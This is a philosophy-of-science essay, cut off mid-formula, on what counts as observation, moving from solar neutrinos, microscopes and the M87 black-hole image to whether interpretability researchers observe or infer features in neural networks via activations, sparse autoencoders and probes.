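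To learn about the centre of the Sun from these atoms, physicists needed theories of the source, of how neutrinos travel, and of the detector. The tank could detect only neutrinos above a certain energy, which excluded the great majority of those the Sun emits. Most of the predicted captures were of neutrinos from the decay of boron-8, which the Sun makes in a rare side branch of its main reactions. The amount of boron-8 it makes depends very strongly on the core's temperature, so physicists could use the count to learn about the core, but only if they had a detailed model of the Sun. The team also had to know how often chlorine captures a neutrino and whether they were getting the argon out of the tank. They tested the extraction by adding a known amount of non-radioactive argon, and recovered about 95 per cent of it.

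### What "directly observed" means

By Shapere's definition, something is directly observed if a suitable receptor receives information from it and the information arrives "without interference". The receptor can be a tank of chlorine that detects neutrinos from the sun's core. These neutrinos meet the condition because they almost always arrive unaltered, but light from the core does not meet it. Someone who studies sunlight therefore observes the sun's surface directly and its core at best indirectly. Peter Kosso's dissertation, *Observability and Observation in Physical Science* (1986), similarly analyses observability in terms of the information people can receive by interacting with things, and relies on scientific theories to specify that information.

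Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, explains how Shapere answered the objection that the physicists inferred everything they said about the core. Shapere granted that they did, if any conclusion that involves calculation is an inference. But he thought that what matters in the search for knowledge is whether anyone has a specific reason to doubt the conclusion, and where nobody does, he was willing to call it non-inferential. Carnap's physicist took much the same attitude to his ammeter when he said that the step from the pointer to the current was too secure to worry about.

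The solar neutrino experiment is an awkward example for this reply, because in 1982 physicists did have a specific reason for doubt. The tank was registering only about a third of the predicted neutrinos, and the error might have been in the model of the Sun, the theory of neutrinos or the experiment.

The mistake turned out to concern neutrinos. They come in three types, and the chlorine tank could detect only one. According to the Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths*, physicists using a detector in a nickel mine in Sudbury, Ontario, found that about two-thirds of solar neutrinos change type on their way to the Earth. Physicists now think that most of the change in boron-8 neutrinos happens as they pass through the dense matter of the Sun. The total for all three types agrees well with the models' predictions. Because the neutrinos change on the way, Shapere's main example of direct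 observation may not satisfy his own definition.

But this discovery didn't make neutrinos a worse source of information about the Sun. Once physicists knew how neutrinos change, they could allow for it, and they learned more about the core than they had known when they believed the neutrinos arrived unaltered. This supports Chakravartty (2003), who suspects in *The Reality of the Unobservable*, a review of a book to which Shapere contributed, that the difference between direct and indirect observation doesn't in itself matter for knowledge. People can recover information from a signal despite a great deal of interference if they understand the interference well enough, and even an undisturbed signal is of little use to someone who doesn't understand where it came from.

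Ahmed gives a historical example of the second situation. Light from the Moon reached Galileo's telescope practically undisturbed, so by Shapere's definition Galileo directly observed the lunar mountains. Many of his contemporaries still doubted that they were mountains. Galileo saw a pattern of bright and dark spots and inferred mountains because the pattern resembled the way the rising Sun lights up mountains on the Earth. This argument assumed that the Moon is a body like the Earth, which his critics did not accept.

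Ahmed also points out that one of Shapere's two ideas can apply without the other. If physicists trusted what they learn about the core from sunlight as much as what they learn from neutrinos, conclusions from sunlight would be non-inferential in Shapere's sense, even though the light had been scattered countless times. Something close to this had happened by the late 1990s, when astronomers had used ordinary sunlight to study how the Sun's surface vibrates and had worked out the speed of sound through most of the interior. The speed matched the standard model of the Sun to within a fraction of one per cent, which was a strong reason to suspect the theory of neutrinos rather than the solar model.

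Linden (1992), in *Shapere on Observation*, raises a more technical objection. Shapere's definition allows no interference at all, but in his examples interference is only improbable, since a few neutrinos do interact on the way out. Linden thinks the only plausible repair is to ask how much the information has been altered, but argues that even then the definition doesn't give a sufficient condition for observation.

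It is also unclear where the information's journey ends and the receptor begins. After a neutrino reaches the tank, the information passes from an argon atom to a decay, an electrical pulse and a calculation. Shapere doesn't count this as interference, because physicists control what happens inside their apparatus. Ahmed tests the idea on a proposed space telescope that would sit 650 to 800 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and would use the Sun's gravity as a lens to photograph planets around other stars. The astronomers who proposed this method call it direct imaging. If the Sun is part of the instrument, no one can adjust that part. Otherwise, the light is bent before it reaches the receptor, and astronomers have to infer the planet from the bent light.

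In Shapere's sense, "observed" means more than "reliably inferred", because observation requires a signal from the object. Astronomers can predict next year's eclipses with great confidence, but nobody would say that they have observed them. Similarly, a physicist who calculated the temperature of the Sun's core from its mass and brightness would have predicted neutrinos without detecting any. Davis's team detected some, and their results could have shown the prediction to be wrong. But observing something in this sense doesn't make a conclusion about it more certain. For three decades, physicists were observing the Sun's core in Shapere's sense without knowing how to interpret their results.

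Van Fraassen would say that the team detected neutrinos but observed only their instruments. He could still call the sun's core observable, since he and Monton have discussed how far away a person would have to stand to see it if it existed on its own. He and Shapere could therefore agree about which things are observable and disagree only about whether anyone has observed the core. They would also agree that the neutrino count was a problem for some theory, because an empirically adequate theory has to fit the counter's readings.

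Ahmed agrees with Shapere that nobody has to perceive anything when a neutrino arrives, but thinks that somebody has to understand what the signal means before there is an observation. He imagines a highly intelligent machine that captures the signal, analyses it and writes the report. He finds it hard to deny that such a machine has made an observation. But if no one could follow how it processed the data, he doesn't see what would show that its report was reliable. Shapere was confident in the tank because physicists understood each step inside it.

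### Extending a sense and adding a new one

An empiricist who finds Shapere too generous might still want to allow some instruments. Paul Humphreys sorted them in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), and Dellsén uses his categories in an argument about sharper senses. In extrapolation, an instrument widens the range of a property that people can already perceive. Someone with good eyes and a ruler can measure an object's size to about half a millimetre, and with an optical microscope to about a micrometre. In augmentation, an instrument gives access to a property people can't perceive at all, such as a magnetic field or electron spin.

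Dellsén expects many empiricists to reject augmentation on the grounds that a scientist who claims to observe an electron's spin has really observed a number on a screen. He finds this objection plausible for augmentation but much less plausible for extrapolation, where people seem to use a microscope to look at what lies under it.

Whether people can check an instrument against a human sense is a better reason for treating the two differently than how they seem to the user. When an instrument extends a sense, people can usually compare the two over some range. For example, they can measure a coin's thickness with a ruler and with a microscope, and see whether the results agree. In the early history of the thermometer, which Ahmed takes from the philosopher Hasok Chang, people first trusted thermoscopes (thermometers without a scale) because they broadly agreed with what hands could feel.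 Later, people trusted the instruments enough to correct judgments made by touch. No such check is possible for neutrinos, because people have no sense to compare the tank with.

This makes augmentation harder to check, but not impossible. Davis's team could add argon and measure how much they recovered, and the Sudbury team could count neutrinos by a different method. An empiricist who accepts extrapolation because people can test it would need to explain why these tests don't justify accepting augmentation too.

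Humphreys's distinction also applies to properties, and a single instrument can reveal properties of both kinds. An electron microscope shows the size and shape of a cell's parts, which people can perceive unaided in larger things. It also shows how strongly each part scatters electrons, which people cannot perceive unaided in anything. Skaer's dense bodies were dense in that they scattered electrons strongly. The contrast in density makes their shape visible in the picture. So it would be odd to say that biologists observe the bodies' shape and position but only infer their density to electrons, as someone who allows extrapolation but rejects augmentation could.

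### Whether the eye needs less theory than the microscope

In *Seeing the Unobservable*, Alspector-Kelly (2004) argues that van Fraassen needs an account of perception on which people see things only with the unaided eye. He thinks no plausible account has this result once philosophers ask what makes perception a good source of knowledge.

In one argument, as Kusch sets it out, Alspector-Kelly responds to van Fraassen's claim that people can study how a tree is related to its reflection but can only postulate how a microscopic object is related to its image. He answers that people who look straight at a tree also rely on postulated relations. They assume that the light has travelled from the tree in the usual way and that the cues to its distance aren't misleading. Such cues can fail in an Ames room, where the slanted floor and walls look square from one peephole, so a person in one corner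 looks like a giant and a person in the other looks tiny. Alspector-Kelly thinks that if people can see a tree despite relying on such assumptions, they can see a paramecium through a microscope.

Kusch replies that a person can see a tree without having heard of any of this, as children do, but specialists in electron microscopy have to learn a long list of things that can go wrong and rule them out. He admits that doctors and schoolchildren use simpler microscopes without understanding them, so he claims only a difference of degree. The difference is real, but it concerns how much a user has to learn and has little to do with whether a trained user sees what is on the slide. Hacking's technicians also had to learn a lot, though it was mostly a skill.

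Alspector-Kelly's other main argument rests on scientific findings about the eye and the electron microscope. He thinks two considerations guide how people use the word "see". The process that links an object to the perceiver should be reliable, which he calls correlation, and what the perceiver seems to see should really be there, in about the right place, which he calls fidelity. People say they see things with night-vision goggles, television and the Hubble telescope, even though these all send light or signals to the eye by unusual routes. Scientists have found that an electron microscope forms images as reliably as the eye does. An empiricist wants to learn from experience and has to rely on science to determine how far experience reaches, so Alspector-Kelly concludes that a consistent empiricist will count what the microscope shows as part of experience. If van Fraassen simply chooses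 to stop at the naked eye, he may not contradict himself, but he can no longer claim that empiricism supports his choice.

Kusch doubts that reliability alone explains how people use "see". Speakers of Finnish and Hungarian talk of seeing a dream, presumably because dreaming resembles sight. He also cites the philosopher Joseph Pitt on pictures from the Hubble telescope and from microscopes that image surfaces at the atomic scale. People at first readily say they are seeing galaxies or atoms, but begin to take it back when they learn that a computer added all the colours. Kusch points out that nobody has established whether they take it back because the picture seems less faithful or because the process seems less like ordinary sight.

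In his main reply, he grants, for the sake of argument, that the microscope is as reliable as the eye. He says the two still differ because unaided sight requires one kind of theory, about the eye, while aided sight requires at least one more, about the instrument. A constructive empiricist needs a theory of what the eye can do to state her position, so she has to believe what that theory says about the eye's reliability. She doesn't need to believe the theory of the microscope. If it describes a correlation between organisms on a slide and images on a screen, she can take this as shorthand for a correlation between the visible preparation and the visible images.

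If the point is about the risk of error, the number of theories is a poor guide to it. If two theories are each independently 99 per cent likely to be right, there is about a 98 per cent chance that both are, which is better than one theory that is 90 per cent likely to be right. Adding the theory of an instrument to the theory of the eye can't make it more likely that all the theories are correct, but the instrument can make up for the eye's mistakes. Ahmed gives the example of a football referee who is close to a foul and has a clear view, but whose decision the video assistant can still overturn. Football's rule-makers allow this even though the video depends on more theory than the referee's eyes do.

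Kusch's point is more about which theories a constructive empiricist needs to believe, but eyesight and microscopes differ less in this respect than he suggests. The modern theory of eyesight describes photons striking light-sensitive molecules in the retina, and she can't be required, by her own standards, to believe that part. She can believe the theory's observable consequences, for instance that people in good light reliably report things above a certain size, but she can believe the observable consequences of the theory of the microscope as well. The remaining difference is that someone can check a person's report of a tree by going up to the tree, and no one can do this with a bacterium. Van Fraassen started with that difference, so counting theories doesn't supply a new reason to care about it.

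Kusch shows that a constructive empiricist can consistently restate scientists' reports about electron microscopes in this way. But Alspector-Kelly is right that science gives the restated version no special standing, and someone who prefers it needs a reason from outside science.

### A picture that had to be computed

In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration published the first picture of the region around a black hole, showing a lopsided bright ring around a dark centre in the galaxy M87. Software had to construct the picture from very incomplete data, so no one could have seen it by looking into an instrument. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, examine why anyone should trust the result.

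The collaboration recorded radio waves in April 2017 with eight telescopes at six locations, and combined the recordings so that the telescopes acted as a single instrument almost as wide as the Earth. The smallest angle such an array can resolve is about λ/B, where λ is the wavelength and B is the greatest distance between two telescopes. With a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres and a distance of 10,700 kilometres, this is about 25 millionths of an arcsecond, close to the collaboration's figure of 20. That resolution is just fine enough to pick out an object the size of an orange on the Moon, provided it emitted radio waves. The ring in M87 is about 40 millionths of an arcsecond across.

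An ordinary telescope of that size would collect light over its whole surface, but the array covered only a few small pieces of that surface. Each pair of telescopes measures one component of the picture, which is roughly how strongly the brightness varies across the source at one spacing and in one direction. Seven of the telescopes observed M87, giving at most 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. As the Earth turns, each pair changes its orientation to the galaxy and measures more components, but most are still missing, and noise affects the rest. Infinitely many pictures fit such data. The software must use assumptions about what pictures of the sky are like to choose one, for example that they are fairly smooth or mostly dark. This created a risk that astronomers who expected a ring would build one into the picture.

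The collaboration began by splitting its imaging experts into four teams that were forbidden to communicate. Two of the teams mainly used CLEAN, the traditional method in radio astronomy, which treats a source as a collection of bright points and picks them out one by one, starting with the brightest. The other two started from possible pictures, calculated what data each would produce, and searched for one that fitted both the observed data and some general preferences about pictures. All four teams found a ring of about the same size, brighter on its southern side. They disagreed about its thickness and how the brightness varied around it.

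The collaboration next tested the software on known pictures. It drew a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs, and calculated what the array would have recorded if each had been in the sky. It then ran three programs on these simulated data with thousands of different settings, and kept the settings that recovered the original pictures well. For one program, only 30 of 1,008 combinations passed. The disc was the most important test, because a program that turned a disc into a ring would have shown that the hole in the middle was an artifact. With the chosen settings, the programs recovered a disc. In earlier trials, the astronomers had also reconstructed a picture of Frosty the Snowman.

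Finally, the collaboration ran the three programs on the real data, blurred the sharper results to match the least sharp, and averaged them. This removed detail that might have been real. Doboszewski and Elder compare it to reporting a measurement with wider error bars, because the claim becomes less precise but less likely to depend on the faults of one program.

These precautions guard against some errors better than others. The three programs work in quite different ways and share only one assumption, about the total brightness of the central region, so the same quirk is unlikely to have produced the ring in each. The separate teams are a weaker safeguard because, as Doboszewski and Elder note, experts with similar training may make similar choices. Every team and program also used data from the same array, so a fault in the array would have affected all their results. The collaboration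 compared data from four days and two frequency bands, and checked that the ring remained when it left out individual sites, but no other array could repeat the observation.

Galina Weinstein objected in 2020 that agreement between the programs proves little. She drew on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that when models contradict one another, at most one can be right, so their agreement on a result is no evidence for it. A fourth program might produce a picture with no dark centre and be the correct one. Doboszewski and Elder reply that these programs aren't models of the galaxy, so they can't be true or false as models can. The same program can produce a ring, a disc or a snowman, depending on the data. They quote Katie Bouman, who helped develop the imaging methods, calling the programs "a part of the telescope".

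This answers the point about contradiction well, since two instruments can work differently and both be accurate. A fourth program could still produce a picture without a dark centre, because the data fit such pictures too. But nobody would have reason to prefer that program unless it did as well as the others on the discs, blobs and crescents, and Weinstein doesn't offer one that does.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *How the Event Horizon Telescope Showed Us a Black Hole* maintains that people saw a black hole, although they looked at a processed digital image. By van Fraassen's standard, they saw only the image. Travelling to M87 wouldn't change this, because the eye doesn't respond to radio waves at any distance. An astronaut there might see hot gas glowing, but not the radio emission that the telescopes recorded.

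Shapere's definition gives a more favourable answer. According to Nautilus' *First Black-Hole Image* (2019), the gas around the black hole is almost transparent at this wavelength, and the waves reach Earth almost undisturbed. If the programs are part of the telescope, all the computing happens inside the receptor, and the ring is about as directly observed as anything so far away could be. In Humphreys's terms, the array extends people's ability to perceive shape and size, and gives them a new sensitivity to radio waves.

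But the waves come from hot gas around the black hole, not from the black hole itself. Jamee Elder, one of the two philosophers who studied the image, draws a relevant distinction in her work on gravitational waves, which the two LIGO detectors first registered in 2015. According to Ahmed, she calls the detection of gravitational waves direct because confidence in it depends mainly on knowledge of the detector, which physicists built and can test. She calls the observation of the colliding black holes that produced the waves indirect because it also depends on models of the black holes. Ahmed objects that the physicists needed such models even to recognise the waves in their data.

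That objection has less force against the picture of M87. The collaboration did not use simulations of black holes to choose the settings for its programs, and the case for the ring rests on tests of the instrument and the software. But to get from the ring to a black hole, the collaboration compared the picture with what general relativity predicts for a rotating black hole, and used simulations of hot gas to estimate the object's mass. Someone could accept that astronomers have observed the ring and still say that they inferred the black hole. Ahmed would add that this distinction doesn't settle how confident anyone should be in either, since a well-supported inference can be more secure than a doubtful observation.

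## What is recorded in a neural network and what is inferred

Researchers can copy every weight in a neural network, and every activation it computes for a given input, without disturbing the network. The astronomers who made the picture of M87, by contrast, had only a small part of the data they wanted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that observations in this field are exact and experiments perfectly reproducible. They compare the researcher to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Yet they also call features "unseen entities" that researchers have to posit, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

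### What an exact readout settles

The same prompt can produce slightly different activations from one run to the next, because computers round the results of their calculations and chips may add up the parts of a long sum in a different order each time. In one common number format, 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Researchers can prevent this variation by fixing the order, and even if they don't, they can record exactly what a particular run produced. Lack of access is a bigger limit, because outsiders can't read the activations of a model whose owner keeps the weights private.

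Skaer photographed his platelets with a second microscope because he worried that what he saw might be an artifact. That worry hardly arises for someone who has a network's weights, because they can check an activation by recalculating it, which can be done by hand if the network is small enough. If a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 3, multiplies them by the weights 0.5 and −1, and adds 4, the result is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, so a program that prints anything else has a bug.

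A complete record can still leave a researcher with very little understanding. Suppose a language model has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers at the end of each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A prompt of 1,000 tokens then produces about 655 million numbers, and reading them at one per second would take nearly 21 years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record does explain the output in one sense, because it proves step by step that the input leads to that output. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and consider it a poor one because it is neither short nor illuminating.

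Mitchell (2019) argues in *Instrumental Perspectivism* that a scientific model that included every property of its target with perfect precision would be a duplicate, no more useful to scientists than the target itself. A full copy of a neural network is such a duplicate. Researchers can read from it which numbers the network computed, but they still have to work out which patterns in those numbers matter.

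### From the chip to the feature

When a researcher says she has observed something in a neural network, she could mean the state of a chip, a number in the computation, a display on her screen, or a feature.

While a network runs, memory cells on a chip hold small electric charges. Engineers treat the charges as binary digits, and a number format assigns a value to each group of digits. In bfloat16, a format common in machine learning, the digits 0011111111000000 stand for 1.5. Read as an ordinary binary whole number, the same digits stand for 16,320. The number therefore depends on the format as well as the charges. A researcher looks at a display, such as a column of figures or a passage of text with some words highlighted, and not at the charges or the numbers themselves. From such displays she may conclude that the network has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

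Van Fraassen, Bueno and Shapere developed their criteria for other cases, so applying them to a running network extends their views. On the unaided-senses view, the display is observable but the charges in memory cells are not, because the cells are far too small to see. On an instrument-extended view, the charges may well be observable too. Different charges would have produced a different display, which is roughly what Bueno requires of an instrument. The signal also reaches the screen through circuits that engineers understand and control, as Shapere requires.

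The number is harder to classify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as mathematical objects, functions that assign an output to each input. Numbers and functions are abstract. They have no location and don't emit or reflect anything, so nobody could travel to the number 1.5 and look at it, and no instrument could receive a signal from it. If an activation is simply a number, then nobody observes activations, with or without instruments.

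Abstract objects are already a problem for constructive empiricists, because their definition of empirical adequacy refers to mathematical models. Gideon Rosen pointed out in 1994 that if they suspend judgement about everything unobservable, they must also suspend judgement about these models. It is then unclear how they can believe that any theory is empirically adequate. Some constructive empiricists reply that mathematics is a useful fiction.

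A simpler way to avoid most of the trouble with networks is to treat the number as a description of a machine's state. "The activation was 1.5" can describe a machine just as "the table is 1.5 metres long" describes a table, and nobody has to observe the number to observe the table's length. The two views then disagree about the activation just as they disagree about the charges. This reading also removes a tension in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account. They require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to refer to real, physical entities, but they also call networks inherently abstract. Both statements can be true only if the explanations are about a network running on a machine, not about the function alone.

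Someone could know the number format, the circuits and every activation, and still not know whether anything in the network represents a bridge. Counting more of what instruments detect as observable doesn't help, because researchers can already read the numbers perfectly with instruments. So the old dispute over whether people observe things through microscopes mainly affects how to describe the chip, where hardly anyone doubts the readings.

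### Data and phenomena

A distinction that James Bogen and James Woodward drew in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) fits the step from activations to features better. One of their examples is the melting point of lead, which is about 327.5 degrees centigrade. Anyone can watch lead melt, but thermometer readings of its melting point differ slightly, so a careful experimenter takes several. Suppose five readings are 327.1, 327.9, 327.3, 327.8 and 327.4. Their average is 327.5, which isn't one of the readings. To take this average as the melting point, the experimenter has to assume that the errors are largely independent and aren't all in the same direction.

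Bogen and Woodward call the readings data and the melting point a phenomenon. Data depend on the particular thermometer, sample and experimenter. Phenomena are stable, and people can detect them in different laboratories with different equipment. Scientific theories explain phenomena, but no theory of metals explains why the third reading was 327.3. Bogen and Woodward held that people can usually observe data but usually can't observe phenomena. Van Fraassen, by contrast, defines phenomena as observable.

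Mitchell refers to the distinction when discussing nuclear magnetic resonance, a method for working out the structure of proteins. A strong magnetic field lines up atomic nuclei in a protein solution, a radio pulse disturbs them, and they give off radio waves as they realign. Scientists measure these waves and combine the measurements with the protein's known amino acid sequence to infer where each atom is. Mitchell says that to trust the result, people need to know both that the instrument's output is reliable and that it justifies the conclusion about the protein.

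Mitchell asks whether the same standards apply to machine learning, which she treats as a new kind of scientific instrument. In interpretability, the network is the object being studied rather than the instrument. Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena extends naturally to the inside of a network, although neither they nor Mitchell applied it there. Activations are the data, and features are candidate phenomena. The activations are about as reliable as data can be, so nearly all the risk of error is in inferring features from them.

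That inference differs from the one about lead, where the thermometer readings scatter because of small errors and taking more readings helps cancel the errors. Activations vary because the inputs vary. Suppose the activation along some direction is 4.1 on a page about the Golden Gate Bridge, 3.8 on a guide to San Francisco, and 0.2 on a page about the Brooklyn Bridge. None of these numbers is an error, and a researcher would learn little from their average. The researcher has to work out what the inputs with high values have in common, which could be the bridge, the city, or something people have no word for.

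If every page about the bridge also mentions the city, reading more such pages won't help distinguish the two. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point about sentiment and topic in *Position*. When sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that relies on those changes can't separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. A person needs a magnet to tell them apart.

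The data include the latents of a sparse autoencoder and the outputs of a probe, as well as activations. Each has an exact value for a given input, which anyone with the same network and the same autoencoder or probe can reproduce. A researcher can record these values without taking any position on features. She starts to infer when she says what they show about the network.

### What "feature" can mean

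Whether a feature is recorded or inferred also depends on how a researcher defines "feature". Joshi and colleagues list four definitions that interpretability researchers currently use.

In early work, a feature was often a single neuron. Programmers build neurons into the network, and their activations are recorded, but researchers have to infer what a neuron responds to in general. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes the image model CLIP, which researchers could fool by sticking a written label such as "phone" on an apple. Through systematic investigation, researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which explained the mistake. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this mistake.

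Other researchers identify a feature with a direction in activation space. If two neurons have the activations 3 and 4, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Along the direction (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the first, it is 0. The space has infinitely many directions, and each gives an exact number, so the existence of a direction can't be a discovery. Someone who reports finding a "truth direction" is inferring that this direction has a significance most others lack.

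According to Joshi and colleagues, the dominant definition today identifies features with what a sparse autoencoder learns. But a latent is part of the autoencoder, which researchers train separately, and the network itself contains at most a corresponding direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are rarely active and that the network represents them linearly, so that their contributions add up.

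An example adapted from Joshi and colleagues shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a network's activations carry the strength of speech, s, and the strength of music, m, in a sound clip. An autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly using either s and m or s + m and s − m as its latents. If it also prefers to have few active latents, the clips determine which pair it favours. If speech and music usually occur separately, it will favour s and m, because only one of them is active at a time. If they usually occur together at equal strength, it will favour s + m and s − m, because s − m is then zero.

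"Feature" can also mean a component of a circuit, a part of the network that researchers have singled out because it contributes to some behaviour. Showing that a component is a feature in this sense takes more than a list of activations from ordinary runs. Researchers have to change the component or calculate what changing it would do.

Joshi and colleagues deliberately use a minimal definition of their own, in which a feature is any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) in a space of activations or of numbers computed from them. Showing that a feature means anything requires further evidence. This makes it harder to mistake the existence of a direction for the discovery of a concept.

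Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. They judged that readers could think roughly half the claims meant more than the method had established, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They attributed this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings. The result depends on their own view of what such verbs imply, since most of the papers don't state exactly what quantity they set out to estimate.

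### Tools as microscopes

Interpretability researchers often compare their tools to microscopes. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, compared pictures of what neurons respond to with the early microscope images that introduced people to cells. That year, OpenAI published a collection of such pictures called Microscope. In 2025, Anthropic described its method for tracing how a model reaches an answer as a kind of "AI microscope".

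Kästner and Crook argue that people should study sufficiently complex networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the working parts and intervening on them. Programmers specify a network's layers and training procedure, but the structure that matters for its behaviour emerges during training.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of this programme. They discuss Anthropic's account of how a Claude model completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic's researchers built a substitute for the model that was easier to interpret, and used it to draw a graph in which features related to Texas help to produce the answer "Austin". The method tended to split or merge features in ways people couldn't interpret, so they grouped features by hand into "supernodes" with labels such as "say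 a capital". They reported interpretable graphs for only about 35 per cent of prompts.

Pafla and colleagues warn of what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls inscription errors, in which people impose their own categories on a system and then believe they discovered them there. The warning applies more strongly to the label "Texas", which comes from the researchers, than to the connections in the graph, which they checked by changing features and recording the effects. Those effects don't depend on what anyone calls the features. A group of features could affect the answer as the graph implies and still respond to something broader or narrower than Texas.

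A sparse autoencoder is more like the software that produced the picture of M87 than like a microscope, because the autoencoder and the software both rely on assumptions to choose among many descriptions that fit the same data. The astronomers could have narrowed the choice by adding telescopes, but a researcher who has recorded every activation for an input has no more activations to record for it. To learn more, she has to try other inputs or change something inside the network.

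### Using features without believing in them

Joshi and colleagues apply constructive empiricism to sparse autoencoders in a short passage on the philosophical background to their argument. They write that a constructive empiricist can use an autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that those features are the model's real concepts. On this view, the autoencoder is a useful instrument for organising observations and "not necessarily a window into ground truth". Van Fraassen similarly rejected the comparison of microscopes to windows.

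Joshi and colleagues don't say which things count as observable. If van Fraassen's criterion applies, they are the displays, including the model's outputs and any activations that someone prints. The position is then more demanding than it sounds, because accepting a theory in his sense means believing it empirically adequate, not just useful. Autoencoders usually rebuild activations only approximately, and anyone can see the discrepancy by printing both sets of numbers. So a theory that the activations consist only of the autoencoder's features isn't empirically adequate, and even someone with no opinion about whether features are real can accept it only with qualifications.

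Empirical adequacy may also cover too little for engineers, who want to know what a model would do with a prompt that nobody ever enters. Such a prompt produces no display, so there is no observable event for a theory to describe correctly. Ladyman's problem with counterfactuals arises here too, but it is milder because the weights and the rules of arithmetic determine what a correctly working machine would print. A claim about what an astronaut would see near Ganymede depends instead on generalisations about eyes and light.

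In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a more practical standard, that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would help towards some larger goal, and judge their methods by the results. Joshi and colleagues cite van Fraassen as a forerunner of this attitude, though he asks for more than success on chosen tasks. They object that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if researchers can rule out other internal explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. This is a fair objection to anyone who draws the wider conclusion, but a researcher who needs a tool for one narrow task may not have to draw it.

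Joshi and colleagues lean towards structuralism, the view that people can learn from science how hidden things are related, but not what those things are. On this view, s and m describe the same structure as their sum and difference do, as two maps can show the same town on different grids. Evidence can establish the structure without showing that either description is the one the network uses.

Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single true decomposition. Depending on how researchers set up an autoencoder, one broad feature may split into several finer ones, and they often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour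 and intervene. That seems right for broad and fine features, which can both exist. But their answer doesn't help when two decompositions predict different effects of the same intervention, since at least one must then be wrong.

### The no-miracles argument for features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about features. They admit there is no obvious test of whether a feature is real, and rely instead on a version of Putnam's argument from the success of science.

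Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the no-miracles argument first to the network itself. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, and they think this would be a miracle if the networks' internal representations didn't roughly correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. Suppose the explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions show that the activations work as representations. They argue that it would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match how the network works. Their example of a good explanation is a 2023 account by Nanda and colleagues of how a network learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They concede that other explanations fit less well from layer to layer.

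Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argued in 2024 that if Putnam's argument is sound, so is a version of it for successful AI systems. Critics of Putnam can accept this and still reject both arguments.

Van Fraassen's reply to Putnam, that scientists keep the theories that work and discard the rest, applies almost literally to neural networks. Training adjusts the weights until the errors are small, so it is no miracle that the network then does well on similar data. This explains less when a network succeeds on very different data. Even then, success shows only that the network has learned some regularity, not which one. CLIP could label many pictures correctly and still classify an apple as an iPod when a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was stuck to the apple.

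Another standard reply is that the argument neglects the base rate, meaning how common true theories are among the candidates. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the explanations researchers might try is faithful to the network. A faithful explanation always passes their test, and an unfaithful one passes one time in 20. About 51 of every 1,000 explanations will then pass, and only one of those will be faithful. If unfaithful explanations pass only one time in 10,000, an explanation that passes is about 91 per cent likely to be faithful. Predicting the activations at every layer is a stricter test than predicting the output, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right to ask for it. They also concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak.

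Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's version of the argument avoids this mistake by taking account of how often theories in a field succeed. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 explanations pass a test that unfaithful ones pass one time in 20. At most about 50 of the 200 can then be unfaithful, so at least three-quarters are faithful. To argue this way about networks, researchers would have to count the explanations they tried and dropped as well as the ones they published.

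Even the strictest test of this kind can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same activations. The straightforward explanation predicts every activation perfectly because it is the record of them, and it doesn't mention features. An explanation in terms of s and m predicts the same activations as one in terms of their sum and difference, so if either succeeds, the other does too, and neither success is a miracle. This counts against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that there is a unique true explanation for researchers to find.

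A realist could look at how later layers use the activations. If one part of the network responds only to speech and another only to music, it is simpler to describe the network in terms of s and m. But a description in terms of s + m and s − m also gives the right predictions, since s is half their sum. The realist has to treat the simplicity of the first description as a sign that it is true, whereas van Fraassen regards simplicity only as a reason to use it.

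## Whether a probe detects a feature the network has

A linguist who wants to know whether a language model tracks singular and plural can run a few thousand sentences through it, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict from them whether each sentence's subject is singular. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the linguist may report that the layer encodes grammatical number. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, cautions that it is "less obvious" what this success shows. Some researchers have taken it as a sign of how good the activations are, and others only as a sign that the information can be extracted from them.

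### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability. For a yes-or-no property and activations h₁ to hₙ, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + c)),

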